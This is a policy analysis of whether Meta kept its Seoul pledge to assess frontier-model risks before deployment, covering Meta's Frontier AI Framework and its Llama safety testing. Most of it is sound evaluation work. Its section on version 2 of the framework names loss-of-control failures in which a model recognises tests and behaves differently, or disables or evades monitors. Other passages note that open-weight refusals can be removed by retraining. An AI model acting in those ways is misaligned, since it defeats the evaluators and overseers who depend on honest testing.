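# Meta's Seoul pledge to assess risks before deploying frontier models

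## What Meta pledged in Seoul and how to check it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises that Meta and fifteen other companies made to the British and South Korean governments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. In Commitment I, the companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models across the AI lifecycle, including before deployment. A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best existing ones. Meta has released several of its Llama language models since it signed.

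Meta probably kept its promise in the narrow sense, since by its own account it tested its main models before those releases. But Commitment I also lists things an assessment should consider, and Meta has not published enough for an outsider to confirm that it considered them all. How much this counts against Meta depends on how one reads the commitment.

### The summit and the signatories

The Seoul meeting followed a first summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and France was to host the next in early 2025. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a two-day "mini summit" held partly online and partly in Seoul. Companies made their pledges on the first day. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab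 Emirates. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, includes a statement from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. Clegg pointed to Llama 3, which Meta had released a month earlier, and to safety tools for developers who build on it, and argued that "democratizing access to this technology is essential". He didn't mention assessing risk before release, but one shouldn't read much into a press quote, and Meta signed the same text as the other companies.

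That text has no legal force and provides for no inspector or penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the pledges in the press release but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before deployment, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, which cited Politico. When the magazine asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently.

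The pledge gave signatories until the French summit to publish a safety framework, a document on how they would measure and manage severe risks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit that grades the signatories, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February, and its *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) describes the framework as "in line with the commitment" from Seoul. Late in 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories had no framework. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to find out whether the company assessed a particular model, and how well.

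### Commitment I, phrase by phrase

The full text of the pledge is in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Commitments I to V cover identifying and managing risk, Commitment VI covers internal accountability, and Commitments VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders. Commitment I is three sentences long. It uses "will" for signatories assessing the risks of their frontier models, but the weaker "should" for what those assessments contain.

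Meta promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". The text does not define the lifecycle. In the press release, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, referred to "design, development, deployment and use", which would include the period after release. Meta also promised to assess risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate", and the text does not specify who judges what is appropriate. The promise to assess risks before deployment has no such qualifier, which makes it the firmest part of the commitment.

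For the content of the assessment, the text lists "model capabilities" first, then the context in which companies build and release their models. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding security holes in software. Context includes who gets access to the model, through what channel, and with which other tools. The same model can pose a larger risk when a stranger runs it on their own computer than when it runs behind the company's filters.

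Assessments should also consider "the efficacy of implemented mitigations" against the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse". To assess efficacy, a developer has to find out whether its safeguards work, for instance by paying people to try to break them, rather than just list them. The assessment should also cover misuse that the licence forbids, if the developer can foresee that some users will ignore the licence.

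Finally, assessments should consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The examples of outside evaluators are independent third parties, home governments, and other bodies those governments think suitable. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Meta is the United States. The qualifier "as appropriate" appears again here, and a company that used no outside evaluator could cite it as justification.

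Five checks follow from this wording, four of them from Commitment I and one from Commitment VII.

| Check | Question | Wording it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did an assessment take place before Meta released the model? | "will" assess, "including before deploying" |
| Content | Did it take in capabilities, context, foreseeable use and misuse, and whether the safeguards work? | "should consider" |
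| Outside results | Did third parties or governments contribute? | "should also consider", "as appropriate" |
| Lifecycle | Did Meta also assess before and during training? | "will" assess, "as appropriate" |
| Public record | Can an outsider verify any of this? | Commitment VII, with exceptions |

If Meta had released a frontier model without first assessing its risks, it would clearly have broken its pledge. Releasing one without outside testing would be weaker evidence of a breach, because Meta could argue that such testing was not appropriate for that model. Similarly loose wording carried over into the frameworks that companies later wrote. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

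### A duty to assess, and a separate duty to publish

Commitment I does not require companies to publish anything, so a company could run a thorough assessment, keep the results private and still comply fully.

In Commitment VII, the signatories promise "public transparency on the implementation" of Commitments I to VI, with two exceptions. They may withhold information that would increase risk, and sensitive commercial information if the harm from disclosing it would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share more detailed information that they cannot make public with trusted actors such as their home government. Under Commitment VIII, they also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. In a separate passage on best practice, they promise to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Model cards,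 the documents that developers release with models, usually cover these topics, and a company could complete one without disclosing any results about catastrophic misuse.

On a lenient reading of Commitments I and VII together, Meta meets its pledge if it assesses each frontier model internally before release and publishes a general account of its process. The preamble supports this reading, since signatories are to "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework". On this reading, the framework is the demonstration, and the signatories did not promise a report on each model. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, likewise spoke of transparency and accountability on the companies' "plans to develop safe AI". But this reading makes a breach almost impossible to detect, because without a leak or a confession, a company that skipped an assessment would look the same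 from outside as one that kept its assessment private.

On a strict reading, "implementation" means what the company did for actual models. A framework is only a plan, so it can't show that the company carried it out. The exceptions in Commitment VII cover specific information, so a company that withholds something should be able to identify the danger or trade secret involved. Test questions about nerve agents clearly qualify. It is much harder to see how the exceptions would cover the basic facts that an assessment took place, when it happened, which risks it covered, who outside the company took part and what it concluded. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety", which the public can't do from plans alone.

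The strict reading fits the words of Commitment VII better. If Meta published nothing about the risks of a frontier model, and no exception applied, it would have broken Commitment VII. Its compliance with Commitment I would remain unproven, because Meta could have assessed the risks without publishing anything. Critics of the company sometimes conflate these two verdicts, and so do its defenders when they treat the existence of a framework as proof that Meta followed it.

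### Which Llama models count

All eight commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the Seoul text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models. The text doesn't list the most advanced models or set a benchmark for "match", so each company in effect decides which of its models qualify.

The Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) made it less clear which models count as frontier. Its opening section uses the Seoul wording, "match or exceed", but the definition in its appendix covers only models that "exceed" the most advanced ones. Taken literally, the appendix would exempt a model that only matched its best competitor.

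Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is easy to classify as a frontier model. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) describes it as "the first frontier-level open source AI model" and a rival to the best closed models. The research organisation Epoch AI scores models on an index of general capability, and its *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the model second of the 67 tracked at the time of its release.

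Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, is a less clear case. Its output quality was similar to the 405B model's on a fraction of the hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases efficiency-optimized Llama 3.3 70B large language model* (2024). But it came out five months after the 405B model, and Epoch AI's *Llama 3.3 70B* ranks it twelfth of 83.

It is hard to say whether Llama 4 counts as a frontier model. In April 2025 Meta released two versions, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, that was still in training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash across a broad range of benchmarks. Independent rankings were less favorable. Maverick came 15th of 101 models in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, and Scout came 22nd of 100 in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Scout*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models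 show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard version of Maverick ranked 32nd a week after release on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, but cautions that score differences there are often marginal. Behemoth has the strongest claim to frontier status, since Meta reported that it beat GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta had not released Behemoth, so the pre-deployment assessment was not yet due, but the weaker duty to assess risks during training would have applied.

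Under this definition, whether a model counts as frontier depends on how it compares with its competitors, not on how dangerous it is. Scout and Llama 3.1 405B both score 128 on Epoch AI's index, which was enough for second place in July 2024 but only 22nd nine months later. A model of that strength could still do the same harm in 2025, when it arguably no longer counted. Meta could fairly argue that the pledge didn't cover Scout and Maverick, though that would be awkward when it was advertising them as the best in their class. It makes sense to apply the checks to Llama 4 anyway, while noting that the pledge may not cover it.

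### Why open weights raise the stakes

Meta released all of these Llama models as open weights, meaning it published their parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) for download. The Seoul text does not forbid this. Commitment III calls for robust security around "unreleased model weights", which does not cover weights Meta chose to release.

A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for abuse, tighten the filters or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, it can't do any of this for their copies. When Meta announced Llama 3.1, it advertised that developers could retrain the models and run them anywhere "without sharing data with Meta". Users can therefore also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and leave off any separate filter that Meta supplies. This makes the assessment before release the last one that can change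 the outcome. It also makes it harder to judge whether mitigations work, because a safeguard that holds up in Meta's tests may not survive a few hours of retraining by someone else.

Meta draws nearly the opposite conclusion from openness, arguing in the framework that published weights improve the evaluation of risk by letting the wider community assess a model's capabilities independently. The argument has some merit, because outsiders can test a downloaded Llama in ways that they cannot test a closed model. But their results arrive after deployment, too late for the timing check, and the weights don't show what Meta examined before it published them.

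### The events to be judged

- 18 April 2024: Meta (2024) introduces Llama 3.
- 21 May 2024: Meta signs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- 23 July 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.1, including the 405B model, with a technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).
- 6 December 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.3 70B.
- 3 February 2025: Meta publishes the Frontier AI Framework.
- 10 February 2025: the deadline for safety frameworks passes.
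- 5 April 2025: Meta releases Llama 4 Scout and Maverick and previews Behemoth.

Meta released Llama 3 before it made the pledge, so that release could not have broken it. Llama 3.1 followed nine weeks after the pledge. Because a model of that size takes months to build, Meta had presumably done much of the training before it signed, so it is unfair to apply the lifecycle check to Llama 3.1 in full. The timing check still applies in full, since nine weeks is long enough to test a model or postpone its release.

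Meta's promise to assess risks appears to have applied before February 2025, when the frameworks were due. The text attaches that deadline to the framework and gives no starting date for the promise to assess. It also expects signatories to show by the deadline how they "have achieved" responsible development, which implies that they had been working on it for some time. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 therefore fall under Commitment I but not under Meta's own framework, which came later and applies only to "forthcoming" models. Llama 4, released two months after the framework, is the first release that can be checked against both.

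## The risk assessment procedure in Meta's Frontier AI Framework

The Frontier AI Framework sets out a three-stage procedure: anticipate the risks of a planned model, evaluate and mitigate them, then decide whether to release it. The first edition, which Meta numbered version 1.1, is limited to catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. On paper, the procedure covers nearly everything that an assessment should consider under Commitment I. But Meta's own staff make the judgements at almost every important step, and Meta did not promise to publish their decisions.

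### From planning to release

When planning a model, Meta estimates the model's capabilities, uses, benefits, and the computing power it will need. It then chooses a "reference class" of comparable models from Meta or other companies. During training, Meta compares the new model with this class to see whether it is developing as expected and to choose tests and safeguards.

Meta also runs threat modelling exercises, in which experts work out how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe. It holds these periodically, and in advance when it expects a model to go well beyond the current frontier. Outside specialists join "where relevant". If the experts identify a new catastrophic outcome, or a new threat scenario (a description of how someone could cause such an outcome), they design tests for it.

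In the second stage, staff from fields such as engineering, law and policy document the model's risks, the planned safeguards and the residual risk that remains once those safeguards are in place. They consider whether Meta plans to keep the model in-house, share it with a few partners or release it to everyone. The tests can include automated evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model cause harm) and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with a control group who have only existing resources.

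The tests Meta runs on a model depend on the model's abilities. Once a model codes well enough, the company "would typically" test it for cyber risks, for example with CyberSecEval, a test suite that Meta developed and published. Red teaming starts when a model reaches "certain levels of performance" in the relevant field, but the framework does not specify those levels. As examples of mitigations, Meta lists fine-tuning (further training), misuse filters, sanctions screening, blocking by location and staged release. Of these, only fine-tuning changes the weights that people download.

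Finally, the research or product teams review the residual risk, and a leadership team decides whether to ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. The framework provides for refusing release in its risk thresholds, not in this list of options.

### The three thresholds

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | Measure | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
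| High | It gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario, but not enough to enable one | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
| Moderate | It gives no significant uplift | Release, with mitigations that depend on the test results | Depends on the release strategy |

Meta can resume work after a decision to "stop development." If a model appears to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta pauses development, tries to reduce the risk, and looks for other barriers that would prevent the scenario from leading to the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework and reclassifies the model, which can then drop to high risk. If it finds none, development stays on hold until Meta has identified adequate mitigations.

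Meta reasons that each scenario describes an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, but not all of it. This is sensible, since a group that can grow a pathogen may still be unable to spread it. But this reasoning also allows Meta to revise its rules after seeing a bad result.

For models below the critical threshold, Meta weighs benefits as well as risks. It describes both as hard to quantify and gives no rule for trading one against the other. It is unclear how this weighing fits with the instruction not to release a model rated high.

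### What the framework covers

Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to it, with at least one step that Meta can simulate. The harm must be catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody can currently bring it about on the same terms with existing tools. Six outcomes qualified:

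- **Cyber 1:** an automated, end-to-end break-in at a company-sized network that follows best security practice.
- **Cyber 2:** automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-protected software before defenders can patch them.
- **Cyber 3:** widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams at scale.
- **Chemical and biological 1:** the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill.
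- **Chemical and biological 2:** the spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, to highly skilled people.
- **Chemical and biological 3:** the development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people.

Most other companies' policies covered more risks than Meta's. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon also covered AI that automates AI research. The policy of G42, an Emirati company, covered about as few risks as Meta's.

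### One scenario from test to decision

Cyber 1 has a single threat scenario, TS.1.1, in which AI automates an entire attack on a fully patched corporate network. The attack involves breaking in, finding sensitive data, gaining higher privileges, moving from machine to machine and copying the data out. The aim might be to hold the company to ransom or steal its most valuable intellectual property. An attack fits the scenario only if it is fast or costs much less than the same service on the black market.

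One capability that Meta says the model would need is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. In these exercises, a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Meta tests for such capabilities on the first checkpoint, an early saved version of the model. It calls this an "absence validation test", because a model that does badly presumably can't carry out the scenario. In that case, training continues, and Meta typically repeats its evaluations near the end of training.

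If the model does well, Meta has to find out whether it would enable the actual attack. Meta promises assessments that simulate the scenario, but the framework doesn't describe one. A mock company network would be a natural choice. If the model gets into the network but can't complete the attack without an expert's help, Meta may run an uplift study. If people with the model do significantly better than people without it, the model is high risk, and Meta won't release it unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. If the model doesn't help significantly, it is moderate risk, and the leadership team can approve it after reviewing the residual risk. If the model completes the whole attack, Meta pauses development and follows the steps for a critical-risk model.

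Meta sets no numerical thresholds for any of these decisions. It does not specify how many challenges a model must solve to trigger further tests, or how much uplift is "significant". Meta explains in footnotes that the science of evaluation can't yet support fixed metrics, so experts deliberate and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment of uplift.

### Open release and later modification

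Section 4 of the framework covers the form of release. Meta assesses whether the risk would stay within its thresholds if it releases the model as planned. It tests the model with the kinds of tools and scaffolding (software that helps a model act over many steps) that an attacker might add. It also accounts for capabilities, such as automated AI research, that could make the model easier to enhance. It may also consider obstacles that would still stop an attacker, such as the cost or the need for a laboratory.

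This is a reasonable response to Commitment I's requirement that companies consider context, but it has gaps for open-weight models. The framework's main text does not mention outsiders who retrain a model to remove its refusals. The only models for which it explicitly promises to test the robustness of safeguards, through red teaming and attempts to bypass them, are those that Meta is not considering for external release. The general language about deployment could cover both points, and Meta may well test the safeguards of its open models too, but the framework doesn't clearly commit it to doing so. Meta promises to observe models in use after release, and lists better monitoring of open models as a research topic.

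### Disputes over the wording

The framework gives few details on how Meta assesses risk. Meta has two defences. The first is that new capabilities need new tests, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. The second is that publishing every step of a threat scenario could help attackers, but this doesn't justify withholding every pass mark. According to METR, the policies of xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, so companies could publish numbers, even if rough ones.

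The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favors binding safety evaluations, objected to the word "uniquely". It asked whether a model would still uniquely enable a bioweapon if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. The framework's appendix defines the term to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". On a strict reading, if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would fall into the critical category, because the scenario could occur using the other.

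Such a model might still be unreleasable, because the test for high risk is uplift, not uniqueness. But the framework measures uplift against existing resources, including "existing AI models", so Meta's model may add little if a rival has already released something similarly dangerous. Other companies avoided this problem. In the passages that METR quotes, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical risk, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. It is fair for Meta to ask how much worse its own release would make things, but if every company reasons this way, the danger can rise in small steps without any of them crossing a threshold.

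The Center for AI Policy also criticised the requirement that a model possess "all" the enabling capabilities for a scenario, since a model that helps with one important step would escape. This slightly misdescribes the rule, which decides whether a model gets further evaluation, not which threshold it meets. But the effect could be similar, because a model that lacks one capability might never reach an uplift study, even though a human accomplice could supply that capability.

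One commentator doubted that any model could fall in the high category. They argued that every scenario must be impossible today at a given cost, so any model that lowers the cost "uniquely enables" the scenario on some budget and is therefore critical. This seems too strong. The threshold in TS.1.1 is a cost far below black-market prices, and a model could make attacks cheaper without reaching it.

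The phrase "commercially practicable" is harder to defend. For critical models, Meta promises protection against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Critics took this to mean that Meta will protect the weights when that suits its business. The qualifier most naturally applies only to the security measures, so it wouldn't excuse Meta from halting development. No company can guarantee that a determined government won't steal its weights, but "technically feasible" already allows for that. Oddly, the wording is looser for critical models than for the less dangerous high-risk models, whose security promise has no such qualifier.

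Some of these critics were pleased with the document overall. The commentator who questioned the high category called it a stronger commitment than expected from Meta. The Center for AI Policy welcomed the admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, which was a concession from a company that campaigns for open models. METR compared twelve policies, and Meta's was one of eight that included conditions for halting development.

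### Why Meta judges outcomes

Meta starts from outcomes when setting thresholds, whereas many developers start from what a model can do. It gives several reasons for this choice. The same capability can serve good and bad ends, so a threshold based on capability alone could overstate the danger and hold back useful models. Capabilities also change quickly, while the catastrophes worth preventing stay much the same. Finally, a short list of outcomes lets the company concentrate on the most urgent risks.

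The approach has support in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common kind for biological risk, but accepts that thresholds based on outcomes can be "effective proxies of risk". The forum is not neutral, since Meta is a member.

Meta's outcome-based procedure also begins by testing capabilities, so in practice it differs less from a capability-based approach than it appears to. It adds a second judgement, about whether those capabilities would let someone cause the catastrophe. This judgement addresses the risk more directly, but it is harder for outsiders to check, because two honest experts could look at the same test scores and disagree about whether the model meets the threshold.

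### Version 2

Meta replaced the framework in 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April in its change log. The company announced the new framework a day later in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta does not appear to have published a later version by early December 2026.

The new version adds a third domain, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and can't feasibly regain that ability. Meta concentrates on two failures that could lead to loss of control. The first is that developers become unable to evaluate a model before deployment, for instance because it recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The second is that they become unable to monitor it in operation because it disables or evades the monitors. The new domain partly answers the Center for AI Policy's complaint that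 the first version covered only misuse.

The labels for the measures at the upper two thresholds have softened more than the rules have. For high-risk models, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", but version 1.1 already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate, so the change mostly spells out what the old text implied. For critical models, "Stop development" became "Develop with Mitigations". The old text let Meta end the pause once it had "identified" adequate mitigations, while the new text requires Meta to have implemented and validated them.

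The upper thresholds are also easier to reach. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which means being a material factor in it. One part of the critical definition still uses "uniquely enable", and "commercially practicable" also remains. Meta now defines "net new" as impossible without general-purpose AI, which helps with the problem of rival models, but under its definition of an uplift study, the control group still has access to existing AI models.

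Testing before deployment is much more concrete. Meta typically rates a model before applying safeguards, and two named officers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign its risk threshold. For Cyber 1 and Cyber 2, the first test now has a numerical cutoff. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each simple capture-the-flag challenge. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and delays deployment until it has run harder tests. Meta's example of a high result for Cyber 1 is completing one realistic attack on a corporate-scale network without setting off an alert.

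Meta now promises to consider attackers who retrain open-weight models, and to train the models itself in the dangerous domain to estimate how capable others could make them. This fills the largest gap in version 1.1, but some of the pass marks are lenient. On BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse requests that could support biological weapons development, Meta's illustrative standard is 80% refusals or safe responses, or 40% under adversarial attack. A model could therefore meet the second standard while responding unsafely to 60% of attacks. Meta adds that it may set stricter standards for more capable models or riskier deployments.

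Reporting changed the most. In version 1.1, Meta promised only to continue sharing "relevant information" through documents such as model cards and research papers. It did not commit to publishing a model's risk classification, so it fell well short of the strict reading of Commitment VII. In version 2, Meta promises a preparedness report for each open or closed frontier release, with the risk rating, the evidence behind it and the reasons for deployment. "Closed" means a wide release in Meta's products without downloadable weights. Meta may redact trade secrets but should explain why, as far as it safely can. The report need only appear "in a timely manner", so it could come after the release. The new reporting promises did not apply to Llama 4, which Meta had released a year before version 2.

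## What Meta published about risk when it released Llama 3.x, Llama 4 and Muse

Meta published far more about the risks of Llama 3.1 than about the risks of Llama 4. It released Llama 3.1 with controlled studies of whether the model would help attackers. Less than nine months later, it released Llama 4 with a short description of its tests and one conclusion, which was about cyberattacks.

### Llama 3.1 and cyberattacks

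On the day it released Llama 3.1, Meta published *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), a post that describes risk assessments before deployment and red teaming by internal and external experts. The evidence is in two papers from the same day, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and a more detailed paper on cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity paper *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an uplift study with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge with internet access but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3.1 405B to help. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges,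 and timed each phase.

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and saved about nine minutes per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge with or without the model.

Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". That may be right, but the study was too noisy to establish it. They acknowledge that it could detect only large effects, and a 22% gain among 31 novices is compatible with either no real benefit or a substantial one. Everyone also used the model second, so practice from the first hour could have made it look more helpful than it was. Other problems may have hidden a benefit. Some sessions overran into participants' meetings, and some participants were reluctant to interrupt the model's long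 answers because they wanted the observers to have the full output.

Meta also tested whether the 70B and 405B models could carry out a ransomware attack on their own. The models controlled one virtual machine and tried to break into another, a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. They found open ports and sometimes identified weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit one failed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 20 runs for the 70B model and 23 for the 405B model. The cybersecurity paper reports 85 in total, perhaps because it includes runs with other companies' models.

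In a phishing test, the models tried to persuade simulated victims to compromise their own security, for example by installing malware. Human graders gave Llama 3.1 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The 405B model succeeded in 14% of attempts and the 70B model in 24%, but these rates are rough guides at best, because Llama 3 70B both played the victims and judged the outcomes. Meta concluded that its models were unlikely to pose a greater risk than the alternatives already available, which is a weaker finding than that they were safe.

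### Llama 3.1 and chemical and biological weapons

Unlike the hacking study, the weapons study had a separate control group. Teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack, including how they would obtain, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

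Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. To reduce bias, they used a Delphi process, in which experts typically revise their ratings after seeing those of their peers. The teams with Llama did not do significantly better, either overall or when Meta separated the results by model (70B or 405B) or by type of scenario (chemical or biological). Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely or more dangerous.

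This was a serious experiment, and in one respect it was stricter than Meta's later framework, which lets control groups use existing AI models.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not give the number of teams, their scores or the size of the difference between the groups. Meta says a preliminary study confirmed that the sample was large enough, but without these numbers, outsiders can't tell how small an uplift the study could have detected. The teams only wrote plans, so the study could not measure whether the model would help someone in a laboratory. The study also did not include highly skilled people, who feature in two of the framework's three chemical and biological outcomes.

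The Center for AI Policy was unimpressed, as the title of its *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* suggests. But its own model legislation would not have demanded much more, because the computing power used to train Llama 3.1 would have triggered registration and basic benchmark tests, but not a full licence application.

### Could attackers remove Llama 3.1's safeguards?

Because Meta published the weights, the most relevant tests use versions of the model without safeguards or with further training in a dangerous field. Meta ran some tests without safeguards. For the phishing test, it used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3, which lack the usual safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

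It is less clear which version of the model the weapons teams used. If they used the ordinary chat model, it may have refused some of their requests, which could partly explain the lack of uplift. A determined group could remove those refusals by further training.

Meta does not report training Llama 3.1 on hacking or weapons material to see how much more dangerous it could become. Wan and colleagues concede that attackers may have more success with autonomous attacks if they fine-tune the model or build better software around it, but they rate that risk as low because the model performed so poorly.

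Across Meta's benchmarks, its main separate filter, Llama Guard 3, reduced the number of responses that violated its safety policies by 65% on average. In English, the filter reduced them by 86% but roughly doubled the rate at which the system refused harmless requests. Meta acknowledges that its safety benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't reproduce them. The cybersecurity paper recommends the filter to cloud companies that host Llama, but attackers who run their own copies can leave it off.

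### Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3

In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2 in four sizes. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes the 11B and 90B models, which can process images, as "small and medium-sized", and the 1B and 3B models as lightweight text models for phones and similar devices. None of them was plausibly a frontier model, so Commitment I probably didn't apply.

Meta nonetheless addressed the risks of these models. *Llama 3.2 1B*, Meta's model card for the two smallest, relies on the weapons and cyber studies from Llama 3.1 on the grounds that the new models are "smaller and less capable". This is reasonable, since a 1B model is unlikely to give attackers measurable help if the 405B model from the same family did not, although the conclusion inherits the limits of the original studies. The card also notes that small models on phones balance safety and helpfulness differently, and recommends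 a lighter version of Llama Guard for them. Meta reported adding safeguards for the image models' new abilities.

Llama 3.3 70B, released that December, is harder to assess. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists Llama 3.1 70B as the base model. The weapons study had covered Llama 3.1 70B, so the study's results are relevant to Llama 3.3. But Meta couldn't assume that the new model was weaker than every model it had tested. In the later Llama 4 model card, Meta (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 scored 33.3 on a coding benchmark, against 27.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.3 also scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

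These gains are too small to suggest that Llama 3.3 was dangerous, but coding and science are the skills that matter most for the risks Meta was studying. It is unclear whether Meta repeated the uplift studies for this release. Llama 3.3 probably wasn't a frontier model either, given its ranking at release. If it wasn't, Commitment I didn't require Meta to repeat the studies.

### Llama 4

The main public record of Llama 4's risks is its model card, which covers both Scout and Maverick. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, found no preprint or peer-reviewed paper for Llama 4. The card has a section on three critical risks:

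| Risk | Methods Meta describes | Result Meta gives |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials | Expert-designed and other tests of whether Llama 4 would help people plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks; red teaming for breaches of content policy | None |
| Child safety | Filtering of training data; expert assessment of the model's outputs; red teaming; benchmarks extended to multiple images and languages | None |
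| Cyberattacks | Threat modelling; tests of Llama 4 and rival models on automating attacks, exploiting security flaws and automating harmful workflows | Llama 4 does not "introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes" |

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) likewise found minimal detail and no quantitative results on weapons or cyberattacks. In its launch post, Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, but it gave no comparable figure for requests about weapons.

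The cyber tests of Llama 4 resemble the procedure in Meta's framework. Meta worked out which capabilities an attacker would need, designed challenges to test for them, and asked whether the model could enable "catastrophic threat scenario outcomes". But the model card does not cite the framework or assign Llama 4 to a risk threshold.

Meta's stated conclusion doesn't settle which risk threshold applied to Llama 4. Meta concluded that the model would not enable a cyber catastrophe, but didn't rule out that it would give hackers significant uplift, which is the test for high risk. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta describes testing whether the model would help attackers but doesn't say whether it would. Meta presumably rated Llama 4 as moderate risk in both fields, since its own rules would otherwise have barred the release.

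The card reports no results from third parties or governments. It mentions working with "subject-matter experts" on red teaming but doesn't say whether they came from outside Meta. The launch post describes a new tool, Generative Offensive Agent Testing, which simulates moderately skilled attackers over several turns of conversation. This lets Meta's human testers concentrate on less familiar risks, but the post doesn't report what the tool or the testers found.

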